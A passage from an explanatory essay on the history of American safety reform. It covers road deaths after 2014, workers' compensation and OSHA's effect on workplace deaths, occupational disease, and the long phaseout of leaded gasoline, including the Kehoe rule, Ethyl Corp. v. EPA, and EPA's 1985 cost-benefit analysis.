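The economy also affects the death rate. The Congressional Research Service counts four abrupt falls in the rate since 1970, all of which coincided with recessions. Each time, progress stalled or reversed as the economy recovered. A study that starts in a boom and ends in a slump will therefore overstate the effect of reform.

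Comparison with other rich countries gives a rough idea of how much improvement was possible. Until the mid-1960s the United States had the safest roads in the world. Oster and Strong report that by 2002 it had dropped to tenth in deaths per mile and sixteenth in deaths per registered vehicle. Its own rate kept falling in the decades after the 1966 acts, but it lost its lead because nearly every other high-income country improved faster. Part of this may be because countries with more dangerous roads have more easy gains available, but that doesn't explain why they overtook the United States. Between 2010 and 2016, 26 of the 32 countries in an International Transport Forum comparison reduced their road deaths, some by more than 30%, while American deaths rose by 14%.

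So the American record supports only a weak form of premise 2. Reform contributed, probably substantially after 1966, but no one has a firm figure for how much. The comparison with other countries also suggests that tens of thousands of Americans died because reform was slower than it could have been.

### The rise after 2014

The American death rate reached its lowest level on record in 2014, at 1.08 per 100 million miles, with 32,744 deaths. Then both figures rose. NHTSA gives these totals:

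| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2016 | 37,806 | 1.19 |
| 2019 | 36,355 | 1.11 |
| 2020 | 39,007 | 1.34 |
| 2021 | 43,230 | 1.38 |
| 2023 | 41,025 | 1.26 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |
| 2025 (estimate) | 36,640 | 1.10 |

The number of road deaths depends on both how far people drive and the death rate per mile, and both changed in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Americans drove about 11% less in 2020 than in 2019. If the death rate per mile had stayed the same, about 4,000 fewer people would have died than in 2019. Instead, the rate rose by 21%, and deaths rose by 7%.

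Deaths have fallen every year since 2021. NHTSA estimates 16,750 deaths in the first half of 2026, 2.5% fewer than a year earlier, and a rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. Nearly all of the decline came in the first quarter, and second-quarter deaths were only 0.2% lower than a year earlier. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates*, which use a broader definition of a road death, give 18,460 deaths and a rate of 1.12 for the same six months.

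By 2025 the death rate was almost back to its 2014 level, but deaths were still 12% higher, mostly because people were driving more. From 2015 to 2025, about 66,000 more people died than if yearly deaths had stayed at their 2014 level. Even a lasting correction can reverse for long enough to cause that many deaths.

Pedestrians accounted for a disproportionate share of the rise. They made up 13% of road deaths in 1997 and 18% in 2024, when 7,080 pedestrians died, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate by Sub-Categories* (2026). The National Safety Council's *Deaths by Type of Incident* reports that pedestrian deaths rose 31% over about ten years. All road deaths rose 13% between 2015 and 2024, according to the Council's figures.

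Pedestrian deaths have since begun to fall. NHTSA expects a 2025 total of 6,529, while *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (2026), from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, projects 6,732, still 5% above the pre-pandemic level. Cyclist deaths, however, rose by 4% in 2025, while deaths among people in passenger vehicles fell by 10%.

More than three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen at night, and three in five happen where there is no sidewalk. SUVs and pickup trucks account for over half of pedestrian deaths, but this does not prove that they are deadlier than ordinary cars, because Americans drive many of them. Weight does, however, shift danger from one road user to another. When a car collides with one twice its weight, the driver of the lighter car is about twelve times as likely to die as the driver of the heavier one. A heavy vehicle can therefore protect its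 owner while endangering other people, even if the owner drives no differently, which is a separate problem from the one Peltzman described.

Many of the vehicle standards of the 1960s, such as those for seat belts, head restraints and steering columns, protected people inside the vehicle but did nothing for pedestrians. The pedestrian death rate per mile can also fall while more pedestrians die, because it divides their deaths by the distance that other people drive. This happens if, for example, driving increases by 10% and pedestrian deaths increase by 5%.

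## Workplace deaths: making employers pay for accidents

Around 1900, American employers chose the machines and the pace of work, but when a worker died, his family bore most of the cost. Aldrich, in a 2001 history of American workplace safety, argues that accidents cost employers so little that they developed their methods with little regard for safety. In 1900–04, about 3.5 of every thousand American bituminous coal miners died at work each year, compared with 1.3 in Britain. Geology explains part of that gap. American coal lay near the surface, and the cheapest way to mine it required a lot of blasting and scattered the miners among separate rooms, where nobody could supervise them closely.

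### The three defences

An injured worker could sue, but he had to prove that his employer had failed to take due care. Even then, the employer could escape payment with any of three defences under the common law, the body of rules that judges had built up case by case:

- *Assumption of risk*: the worker knew the danger when he took the job. A steeplejack who tripped and fell off a steeple would probably get nothing.
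- *Fellow servant*: another worker caused the accident. A miner could not usually recover anything if the roof fell because a colleague had propped it badly.
- *Contributory negligence*: the worker was careless too, like a motorman who took a turn too fast and hit a wall.

Some legal scholars defend these rules as efficient. They argue that workers who knew a job was dangerous could demand higher pay and buy accident insurance with it, and that the fellow-servant rule gave workers a reason to report careless colleagues. This defence assumes that workers knew the risks, that insurers would sell them enough cover and that the courts were easy to use. A case could take four years, and the witnesses often worked for the company being sued. Most families settled. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) brought together surveys of what the families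 of men killed at work received. About 44% got nothing from the employer. The average payment, including those families, was 56% of one year's earnings.

Enforcing the law more strictly would not have solved this. In the surveys of accident causes that Fishback and Kantor cite, employers were negligent in at most 48% of cases, so courts that followed the rules exactly might have left even more families with nothing.

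### How compensation changed the incentive

Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted workers' compensation, which made employers pay a fixed scale of benefits for almost any injury at work, whoever was at fault. In exchange, workers generally lost the right to sue. New Jersey's 1911 law gave a dead worker's family 45% of his wage for up to 300 weeks. *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) values those payments at $1,840 for a man earning the national average wage of $14.83 a week, discounting future payments at 5% a year. That is more than two years' earnings, and some states' benefits were worth more than five years' earnings.

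This changed employers' calculations. Suppose a mill has 1,000 workers on that average wage, and two of them die each year. Machine guards would cost the mill $1,500 a year and prevent one of the deaths.

1. Under the old law, a death costs the mill about half a year's earnings on average, or $385. The guards cost far more than they save.
2. Under the New Jersey law, a death costs $1,840. If the mill pays its own claims, the guards save it $340 a year after their cost.
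3. If the mill instead buys insurance at the same rate as every other mill, its premium stays the same when fewer workers die. The guards save the insurer money and the mill nothing.
4. If the premium is *experience-rated*, meaning that it depends on the firm's own accident record, the mill gets some of the saving back. A premium that falls by 90 cents for each dollar of claims avoided saves the mill $1,656, so the guards are worth buying. At 50 cents per dollar it saves $920, and they are not.

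A law that raises payments to families may do little for safety if insurance spreads the cost evenly across employers. Early premiums depended only partly on a firm's accident record. According to Fishback, most states let financially sound firms insure themselves. Those firms paid for their own accidents, like the mill in step 2. Aldrich reports that small firms paid much the same premium whatever their record, and that the new laws had little effect on them.

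Employers did not bear the whole cost either. Fishback and Kantor found that employers in three dangerous industries passed some of it on to non-union workers through lower wages, but had less success with union members. That weakens the claim that employers paid for accidents, though a firm could still save money by preventing them.

Many employers wanted these laws because a fixed scale would make their costs predictable at a time when juries had begun to award larger sums and several states were weakening the three defences. *Liberalism at Work*, a critical history of American workplace safety policy, adds that steelmakers wanted to keep unions out and feared that accidents would make workers more militant. Small manufacturers resisted until larger firms agreed to pool risks with them. The American Federation of Labor, the main union federation, was slow to support the laws because it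 had preferred to strengthen the right to sue. This case fits premise 3 of the argument from precedent better than smoking does, because the most powerful companies helped to design the reform.

### Whether it reduced deaths

The best evidence in favour comes from machinery accidents. The economist James Chelius compared 26 states between 1900 and 1940 and found that deaths from these accidents fell after states adopted compensation or stronger liability laws, even after accounting for safety regulations. David Buffum reanalysed the data with more control variables and reproduced the result using Chelius's method, but with other reasonable methods the effect was smaller and he could not rule out that it was zero. Buffum also found that a federal liability law reduced accidents on the railroads. By Aldrich's figures, the cost to a railroad of a worker's death rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000.

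Individual industries became much safer. Deaths per hour worked in steelmaking fell by about two-thirds between 1910–13 and 1937–39, and manufacturing injuries per hour fell by 38% between 1926 and 1939. Large firms guarded machines, hired safety engineers and set up safety committees. But compensation was not the only cause of the improvement. Workers also changed jobs less often, so fewer of them were new and accident-prone, and electrification improved lighting and removed some dangerous drive machinery.

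In coal mining, workers' compensation seems to have raised death rates. Price Fishback studied the 23 leading coal states from 1903 to 1930 and found that death rates were 28% higher under workers' compensation, after controlling for mining regulations, coal prices, machinery and strikes. Buffum used a slightly different sample and found they were 19% higher.

Fishback's explanation is *moral hazard*, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will cover part of the loss. Mines paid miners by the ton, so a miner who stopped to set a new roof prop lost earnings. Under the old law, he also knew he would probably get nothing if the roof fell on him. Compensation reduced that second worry. If a shortcut led to an accident, he would usually expect a sprained ankle or a broken leg rather than death, so the prospect of compensation could make him more willing to take the risk. The mine owner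 now had more reason to prevent roof falls, but doing so meant hiring supervisors to walk long distances between rooms, which cost more than paying the claims.

Better reporting could also produce such a rise. Fishback and Kantor (2000, *Appendixes*) found that reports of serious non-fatal accidents rose two- to tenfold after compensation began, so the injury figures from those years are nearly useless for judging the reform. Reported deaths did not jump in the same way, so the coal result probably reflects real deaths. Together, the studies suggest that charging employers for accidents worked where they could cheaply control the danger, as with factory machines, and failed where only the worker could.

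### Mine-safety law and the 1970 act

Coal mining needed other measures. Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910 to do research but gave it no power to regulate. Its engineers promoted safer explosives, better ventilation and a layer of rock dust to keep coal dust from igniting. Federal inspection began only in 1941, after six explosions killed 276 men in 1940. The CDC reports that explosions killed 477 American coal miners a year in 1906–10 and fewer than three a year in 1991–95.

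The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 set mandatory standards for all coal mines and gave inspectors much stronger powers. The death rate in coal mining fell by about half between 1966–70 and 1971–75. Some of that fall may be due to the continuing move from underground to surface mining, which is safer. But in Aldrich's figures the coal injury rate had barely changed during the 1960s, so the timing is evidence that the law helped.

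Injuries per hour worked in manufacturing rose by about a quarter between 1960 and 1970. Private bodies wrote most safety standards, and firms could ignore them. The leading body, the American National Standards Institute, gave 160 trade associations but only six unions the right to take part in its committees. The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 replaced this system with federal rules for most workplaces. It created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to set standards and inspect workplaces, and a separate institute to do research.

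Researchers have argued about OSHA's effect ever since. Several early studies found no link between inspections and injuries. Kniesner and Leeth conclude there is little evidence that the agency has reduced accidents or disease. They point out that employers pay an estimated $210 billion a year in extra wages for dangerous work, compared with $132 million in OSHA fines, so wages give employers a far stronger reason to improve safety. This is a good argument against expecting much from fines, but a weaker one against inspections, because inspectors also find hazards that managers have missed.

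The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit workplaces after an accident. These workplaces tend to have high injury rates, which makes inspections look harmful, but their rates also tend to fall after a bad year anyway, which makes inspections look helpful. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) avoided both problems in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* by studying inspections that California's safety agency had assigned at random to some firms in dangerous industries between 1996 and 2006. They compared 409 inspected firms with 409 that the agency could have picked but did not, matching each pair by industry, region and number of employees. They counted injuries from compensation claims instead of the firms' own safety logs, because an inspection can lead a firm to keep fuller logs and so appear more dangerous.

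Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and the improvement lasted at least five years. There was no sign that firms cut jobs to cover the cost. The 95% confidence interval for employment ran from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%. The estimate for sales was much less precise and could not exclude a fall of 8%.

Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* summarises a later, much larger test of federal inspections by the same researchers. Among 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates, inspection reduced serious injuries by only about 4%, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). The true effect may be somewhat larger, because OSHA later inspected about a quarter of the comparison workplaces. Inspections probably prevent injuries, but the first study's 9.4% looks like a high estimate.

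Neither figure comes close to explaining the national decline. In testimony to Congress about the California study, Levine (2012) put the number of state and federal inspections at about 100,000 a year, in a country with well over 100 million workers. He also noted that the study could not measure what firms did for fear of an inspection or because they would have obeyed the rules anyway. So the total effect of the 1970 act remains unknown.

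### Safer jobs, different jobs and different counting

A country's death rate at work is an average across trades:

overall rate = sum of (share of workers in each trade × death rate in that trade)

The overall workplace death rate can fall without any job becoming safer. Suppose a fifth of workers are in dangerous trades, with 50 deaths per 100,000 workers, and the rest are in trades with 5. The overall rate is 14. If the dangerous trades shrink to a tenth of the workforce, the overall rate falls by about a third, to 9.5. If instead the death rate in every trade halves, the overall rate falls to 7.

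Both changes happened in the United States, and mining shows them clearly because the CDC gives deaths and worker numbers for the same periods. Between 1911–15 and 1996–97, yearly mining deaths fell about 37-fold, from 3,329 to 89. The death rate fell 13-fold, from 329 to 25 per 100,000 miners, and the number of miners fell by nearly two-thirds. Safer mining accounts for most of the improvement, but if the number of miners had not fallen, about 250 a year would still have died at the later rate. Early records are too poor to repeat this calculation for the whole economy back to 1900.

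Changes in counting distort the trend further. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Workplace fatalities per 100,000 workers, 1970–2013* joins two sources into one series:

| Year | Deaths per 100,000 workers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 18.0 | National Safety Council |
| 1980 | 13.0 | National Safety Council |
| 1990 | 9.0 | National Safety Council |
| 1995 | 4.9 | BLS census |
| 2013 | 3.3 | BLS census |

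The series falls by 82%. More than a quarter of that drop, 4.1 of 14.7 points, comes in the five years when the data source changes. The rate falls by 46% in those years, compared with 18% in the previous five and 12% in the next five.

The death-certificate series helps to correct this because its method did not change. It shows 7.5 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1980, when the National Safety Council's figure was 13.0, and 4.3 in 1995, when the census figure was 4.9. Scaling 7.5 up by the 1995 ratio between the census and death-certificate figures gives a 1980 rate of about 8.5, comparable with the census. The council's rate was 38% higher in 1970 than in 1980, and raising 8.5 by 38% gives about 12 for 1970. A fall from 12 to 3.3 is 72%. This estimate is rough, since it assumes that the council overstated deaths by the same proportion in 1970 as in 1980. But it suggests that the decline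 was real and large, though smaller than the published series shows.

### The latest figures

The decline has since stopped. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026), 5,070 American workers died of injuries on the job in 2024. The rate was 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers, the same as in 2013, after rising to 3.7 in 2022. Nearly half of the drop in deaths between 2023 and 2024 came from fewer drug and alcohol overdoses at work, which has little to do with machine guards or roof supports.

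*Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026), by the Health and Safety Executive, the national regulator, reports that 126 workers died in accidents in the year to March 2026, or 0.37 per 100,000, compared with 495 deaths in 1981. The American rate is nine times as high, partly because the British count leaves out road, air and sea accidents, while transport is the largest category in the American count. Without transport deaths, homicides, suicides and overdoses, the American rate is about 1.3 per 100,000, still more than three times the British rate. The two countries also have different mixes of industries, so this comparison does not measure the quality of their safety laws.

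### Occupational disease

These counts exclude nearly all deaths from illness. HSE estimates that about 13,000 people a year in Great Britain die of lung disease and cancer caused by past exposure at work, mainly to chemicals and dust. That is roughly a hundred times the number who die in workplace accidents.

Compensation gives employers much less reason to prevent these deaths. Suppose the imaginary mill could spend $1,500 a year on ventilation to prevent one death a year, thirty years later. Even if everyone agreed that the mill was to blame, a payment of $1,840 due in thirty years would be worth only about $425 today at a 5% discount rate. The mill may also have closed by then.

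Regulation of health hazards also came later. Before 1970, American workplace rules dealt mainly with safety. An association of government hygienists had published exposure limits for hundreds of toxic substances, but companies generally did not adopt them. OSHA later used many of these limits as the basis for its health standards.

Official counts still seem to miss most work-related illness. American private employers reported 2.3 million injuries but only 109,400 illnesses in 2025, according to *Fewer Injuries, Fewer Counters* (Gelman, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on the new federal figures. In Britain, where surveys ask workers themselves, 1.8 million reported work-related ill health in 2025/26, although the workforce is only about a fifth the size (London Business News, *Workplace injuries and ill health cost Britain £24.6bn*, 2026). The British figure includes long-standing conditions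 and depends on workers' own judgement of the cause, but those differences are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Reported American illnesses fell by 26% in 2025, mostly because employers recorded fewer respiratory cases after the COVID-19 pandemic.

The same employers and governments had far more success with injuries, which happen at a known time to a known person, than with disease. This is awkward for the argument from precedent, because disease builds up unseen for decades and so is the better example of a slow harm.

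Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, is one of the few occupational diseases whose deaths officials can count directly. It killed 2,146 people in Great Britain in 2024, down from an average of 2,508 a year in 2011–2020. Many of them had breathed in asbestos before the 1980s. Deaths from newer hazards may also take decades to appear in the figures.

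## Leaded gasoline: early warnings, late proof and the phaseout

Leaded gasoline killed factory workers within two years of going on sale, and manufacturers soon made the factories safer. The slower danger to everyone who breathed exhaust or lived near a busy road lasted another half-century. Much of the delay in addressing it came from a dispute over the burden of proof. Critics wanted manufacturers to show that leaded exhaust was safe, but until the 1970s American policy followed the manufacturers' position that critics had to show it was harmful.

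### What lead did in an engine

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and lights it with a spark. If the compressed mixture gets too hot, part of it explodes before the flame reaches it. This is called *knock*, and it wastes power and can damage the engine. A fuel's *octane rating* measures how well it resists knock. Higher-octane fuel lets engineers build engines that compress the mixture more and get more work from each gallon.

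In 1921 researchers at General Motors found that a little tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, stopped the knock in their test engine. Refiners had other ways to raise octane, but lead was cheaper. Cars released much of the lead in their exhaust as fine particles. People breathed some of it in, and some settled on soil, dust and food.

Leaded gasoline went on sale in 1923 as "Ethyl". Its label did not mention lead, according to *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (Needleman, 1998). Herbert Needleman was a doctor who later campaigned against lead, so his history is a participant's account.

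### The deaths of 1924 and the Kehoe rule

Workers at all three plants that made tetraethyl lead, two in New Jersey and one in Ohio, soon began to hallucinate and die. Needleman puts the known deaths at 13 to 15 and says more than 300 men became psychotic. Some tried to brush imaginary insects off their arms. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline*, a review of the research, reports that 80% of the affected workers at the Bayway refinery in New Jersey had convulsions and five died.

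The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson was more worried about the public. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech he gave in April 1925, only two years after leaded fuel went on sale. He predicted that conditions would worsen so gradually that the fuel would be "in nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

The makers suspended sales in May 1925, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, called a conference for later that month. He told the participants that no federal law let his service control the product, even if they found that it injured people. *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) is the main account of the argument that followed. Robert Kehoe, a young doctor who advised the Ethyl Corporation, said that if anyone could show "that an actual hazard exists", the company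 would stop selling leaded gasoline at once. Until then, he said, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion. This became known as the Kehoe rule. A New York hospital doctor proposed the opposite rule, that the fuel should stay off the market until someone conclusively showed it was not poisonous, but he persuaded few people.

A committee of seven experts reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban. They warned that wider use might create dangers not yet visible, including chronic disease in susceptible people, and asked for the research to continue. Ethyl adopted the committee's safety measures for workers. The Public Health Service declined to pay for more research on the public and, on Kehoe's advice, left it to the industry. Sales resumed in June 1926. By the early 1970s, American gasoline contained more than 270,000 tons of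 lead a year.

There is a reasonable argument for the Kehoe rule, since no one can prove that a substance is harmless in all circumstances, and a government that banned everything under suspicion would lose many useful products. But Kehoe's promise meant little unless someone independent was looking for proof of harm. The industry built his laboratory, paid his salary apart from one dollar a year from the University of Cincinnati, and for decades funded nearly all American research on lead. As Nriagu points out, the rule suited the company whether or not leaded exhaust was harmful, because sales would continue until someone proved that it was.

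### Patterson, Needleman and the meaning of "normal"

Kehoe's own research had a basic flaw, which was that his comparison groups were also exposed to lead. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others at the same plant who did not, found lead in both groups, and concluded that lead was a normal part of the human body. When critics objected that the whole plant was contaminated, he tested villagers near Mexico City and found lead in them too, but they ate from pottery that contained lead. He also believed that the body normally got rid of as much lead as it took in, and that young children did not develop lead poisoning below about 80 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood.

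Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead isotopes to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from the surroundings kept getting into his samples, so he built an ultra-clean laboratory. His measurements there suggested that other laboratories, including Kehoe's, had been contaminating their own samples.

According to Caltech, Patterson estimated in a 1965 paper that the average American carried up to 100 times as much lead as people did before industrialization. He put the natural level of lead in air at 0.0005 micrograms per cubic metre. City air at the time contained more than 1 microgram, over 2,000 times as much. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and recommended printing it because he thought it would expose Patterson's ignorance of biology. Patterson later told Needleman that he had turned down research money from Ethyl and then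 lost his contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute.

Patterson had shown that people's exposure to lead was far above natural levels, but not that it made them ill. At Senate hearings in 1966, he argued that the body's response to a poison increases continuously with the dose, so severe poisoning was probably the extreme end of a much wider problem. Kehoe testified at the same hearings that there was no evidence of danger to the public, though he conceded that few people would be as certain of this as he was. When the chairman asked whether he was certain, Kehoe replied that he had "more experience in this field than anyone else alive".

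Needleman's studies found lasting damage in children who had no obvious symptoms, according to PBS's *The Man Who Warned the World About Lead*. Doctors had believed that lead poisoning was a short-term illness they could treat. By 1990, researchers had linked levels as low as 15 micrograms per decilitre of blood (µg/dL) to lower intelligence scores and to problems with language, attention and classroom behaviour (Needleman 1990, *What can the study of lead teach us about other toxicants?*). In 1978 that was the average level among American children aged one to five. If the finding was right, lead was harming ordinary children as well as the minority with obvious poisoning.

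### The 1973 rule

Regulation began well before this research was complete. The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control fuel additives that endangered public health or damaged pollution-control equipment.

The second reason was much easier to prove. To meet new limits on other pollutants, carmakers planned to fit new cars with catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Lead ruins these converters, so in January 1973 EPA ordered filling stations to supply fuel with almost no lead for the new cars. General Motors, which had helped to create leaded gasoline, now needed an alternative.

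Converters alone would have reduced lead only as fast as drivers scrapped their old cars, and carmakers might later have found a way to meet the limits with leaded fuel. So EPA also wrote a health-based rule. Its two main drafters, Bridbord and Hanson, describe the work in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009). Both had joined the agency in 1971, at the start of their careers, and they say they got the job because no one else was available. A lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid post, and Ethyl's lawyers questioned Bridbord under oath for two days. An industry delegation told the head of EPA that people needed lead for healthy growth.

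The evidence behind EPA's first proposal, in 1972, was thin. The proposal aimed to keep lead in the air below 2 micrograms per cubic metre, but the agency dropped that figure because the studies behind it had not separated lead in air from lead in food, paint and dust. A 1972 report by the National Academy of Sciences found no conclusive evidence that lead in the air below that level added to the lead in people's blood. Needleman calls the report a failure and notes that industry scientists wrote parts of it and that its organisers left Patterson out.

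EPA now argued that children swallowed lead in dirt and dust, that there was more of it near roads, and that reducing this lead would lower children's total exposure even if no one could say how much of that exposure came from cars. An environmental group sued to force a decision, and in October 1973 a court gave the agency 30 days. That November, EPA issued a rule that gave refiners five years to cut the lead in all their gasoline to an average of half a gram per gallon.

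### Ethyl Corp. v. EPA

Additive makers and refiners challenged the rule in the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. A three-judge panel struck it down two to one, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

The law let EPA act if an additive's emissions "will endanger the public health". The companies argued that EPA therefore had to prove actual harm and show that lead from gasoline was dangerous by itself. The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town without hitting it, so a law about danger must allow action before anyone is hurt. Because lead from all sources mixes in the blood, the agency could also consider what gasoline added to the total.

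Ethyl also argued that the harm must at least be probable. The court replied that danger depends on both the likelihood of a harm and its severity, so a smaller chance of a greater harm can justify action. Suppose one chemical has a 10% chance of injuring a million children, and another has a 90% chance of injuring 10,000. The expected number of injuries is 100,000 for the first and 9,000 for the second, but under Ethyl's test the agency could regulate only the second.

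The ruling still required EPA to have more than a suspicion. The agency had found a "significant" risk, and the court checked that the finding had a rational basis in the evidence. The court also noted that EPA had ordered a gradual reduction, not a ban. But it rejected the Kehoe rule as a reading of this law. "Awaiting certainty will often allow for only reactive, not preventive, regulation," the majority wrote. If one judge in the majority had voted the other way, the health rule would have failed, and the reduction in lead would have depended mainly on how quickly people bought new cars.

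The evidence became much stronger once refiners started using less lead. Between 1976 and 1980, Americans' blood lead fell along with the lead in gasoline, a pattern researchers could see only because of the reduction. Blood lead also rose each summer, when people drove more. In separate experiments, researchers altered the isotopes in gasoline lead so that they could recognise it in blood. These methods all indicated that gasoline had supplied about half of the lead in the average American's blood during the 1970s. EPA had made the first cuts on incomplete evidence, and those cuts helped produce the evidence for later ones.

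### From the 1982 review to the 1985 rule

In August 1981 the Reagan administration announced a review of the lead limits. Everyone involved expected it to loosen them, but EPA tightened them in October 1982. Loeb's *Leading the Charge* recounts that many refiners who had opposed regulation for decades now opposed removing it. One likely reason is that refiners who had already paid to make gasoline with less lead did not want to compete with those who had not. *Unleaded*, an Environmental Defense Fund timeline (Glavinskas and Galst, 2024), dates EPA's change of direction to 1985 but omits the 1982 rule.

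The 1982 rule closed a loophole in the old limit, which applied to the average gallon of all gasoline, including unleaded. Under a limit of 0.5 grams, a refiner whose output was half unleaded could put 1 gram in each leaded gallon. If unleaded rose to three-quarters of output, the refiner could put in 2 grams, and total lead would not fall. The new limit of 1.10 grams applied to each leaded gallon, so total lead would fall as sales of leaded fuel declined.

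They declined more slowly than EPA had expected, because many drivers put leaded fuel in cars designed for unleaded. In a 1983 survey, 15.5% of those cars were running on leaded fuel, which ruined their converters. Policing this would have meant checking more than 100,000 filling stations or testing tens of millions of cars. Even perfect enforcement would not have affected the legal users, who bought about 85% of leaded gasoline. EPA decided to cut the lead at the refinery instead. Its 1985 rule lowered the limit to 0.50 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline that July and to 0.10 grams in January 1986.

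### How the 1985 analysis added up

A presidential order required a *cost-benefit analysis*, which compares, in dollars, what a rule would cost with what it would save. EPA's economists presented theirs in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline* (Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues, 1985).

They estimated the cost with a computer model that found the cheapest way for American refineries to meet demand under a given lead limit. They ran it with limits of 1.10 grams and 0.10 grams, and the difference in cost was $608 million for 1986. If the model overstated refiners' efficiency, the error would affect both runs and mostly cancel out.

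To estimate the benefit to children's health, the economists used the relationship between gasoline lead and blood lead. They predicted that in 1986 the rule would keep 172,000 children below 25 µg/dL, the level at which the CDC recommended follow-up tests. They estimated that each child above that level cost an average of $900 in medical care and $2,600 in extra teaching, so the rule would save about $600 million.

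| Benefit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
|---|---|
| Adult blood pressure | 5,897 |
| Vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Children's health | 600 |
| Other air pollutants | 222 |
| Fuel economy | 187 |
| Total | 7,821 |

Three-quarters of the total came from lower blood pressure, mostly from about 5,000 fewer deaths among white men aged 40 to 59, valued at $1 million each. The studies behind this figure had just come out, so EPA published the estimate but did not rely on it. The other benefits still came to about $1.9 billion, three times the cost.

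The largest of these was vehicle maintenance, because leaded fuel corroded exhaust systems and fouled spark plugs. Savings on maintenance and fuel came to $1.1 billion, so the rule would have paid for itself even if lead had harmed nobody. Drivers kept buying leaded fuel anyway, partly because filling stations charged a premium for unleaded that far exceeded the extra cost of making it. The benefits to children, which were the main reason for the rule, did not quite cover its cost alone.

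That figure for children is low because the economists left out lasting brain damage that treatment and extra teaching could not reverse. They also counted no benefit for children whose blood lead would have been below 25 µg/dL without the rule, although they expected the rule to bring 1.7 million children below 15 µg/dL. These harms were the hardest to prove or price, and EPA did not need to count them to justify the rule.

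### Trading and banking lead

The 1982 rule also let refineries trade the right to add lead. One could put 1.20 grams in a gallon if another made a gallon with 1.00 gram, so the average stayed at 1.10. Suppose each makes 100 million gallons, and removing a gram of lead costs the first refinery 3 cents and the second 1 cent. The second spends $100,000 to remove an extra 10 million grams, and the first saves $300,000 by not removing the same amount. If the first pays the second 2 cents per gram, each is $100,000 better off, and the total amount of lead is the same.

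In 1985 EPA added *banking*, which let a refinery that went below the limit that year save its unused lead rights for 1986 or 1987, or sell them. This gave refineries a reason to cut lead early and gave more time to those that found the change difficult. It did not increase the total lead allowed over the three years. Schwartz and colleagues expected banking to save about $200 million.

Newell and Rogers (2003), in *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*, conclude that the trading system saved hundreds of millions of dollars and that banking made the phasedown faster. Gorman and Solomon (2002), in *Origins and Practice of Emissions Trading*, rate participation as high, compared with low to moderate in EPA's earlier trading program for other air pollutants. They note that early trading schemes in polluted cities lacked enforceable systems for tracking emissions. Lead was easier to track because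 refiners added it in known amounts. A weakness of trading was that it set the total amount of lead but not where people burned it, so some places could have got more than their share.

### What happened to children's blood

Ritchie (2022), in *Many countries have achieved an impressive reduction in lead poisoning*, reports that average blood lead in American children aged one to five fell from 15 µg/dL in 1978 to below 5 by 1990, and that the median was 0.7 in 2016. Bridbord and Hanson report that the share of children above 10 µg/dL fell by 98% between the late 1970s and 1999–2002. The correction lag, counted from Henderson's speech to the 1986 limit, was about sixty years.

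Removing lead from gasoline probably caused the largest part of this fall, but not all of it. If gasoline supplied half of the lead in people's blood in the 1970s, removing that lead would have lowered the average child's level from 15 to about 7.5 µg/dL. Reductions in lead from food cans, paint and other sources must explain much of the rest, although some of the lead in food had come from exhaust.

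The best-known estimate of what children gained is Grosse, Matte and colleagues (2002), *Economic gains resulting from the reduction in children's exposure to lead*. They calculated it in two steps:

1. National surveys showed that average blood lead in children aged one to five fell by 12.3 µg/dL between 1976–80 and 1991–94, and by an estimated 15.1 µg/dL by 1999.
2. Earlier reviews of the research suggested that each extra microgram per decilitre lowers a child's IQ by between 0.185 and 0.323 points.

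Multiplying the smaller numbers gives about 2.3 IQ points and multiplying the larger ones gives about 4.9, close to the published range of 2.2 to 4.7. Grosse and colleagues then assumed that each IQ point raises a worker's productivity by about 2%, and valued the gain at $110 billion to $319 billion for each year's 3.8 million two-year-olds. EPA's 1985 figure for children was far smaller, mostly because Grosse and colleagues counted lasting effects on intelligence, though the two figures also measure different changes.

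The estimate covers lead from every source, so it overstates what the gasoline rules achieved alone. Researchers inferred the IQ gain from studies comparing children with more and less lead in their blood. Those children often differed in other ways, such as family income, and statistical adjustments may not fully remove the effects of those differences. The calculation also assumes that each microgram has the same effect at every level of exposure. If the first few micrograms do the most damage, as some later research suggests, the gain from a fall that began at 15 µg/dL could be smaller or larger than estimated, depending on where the fall ended.

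### The end of leaded road fuel

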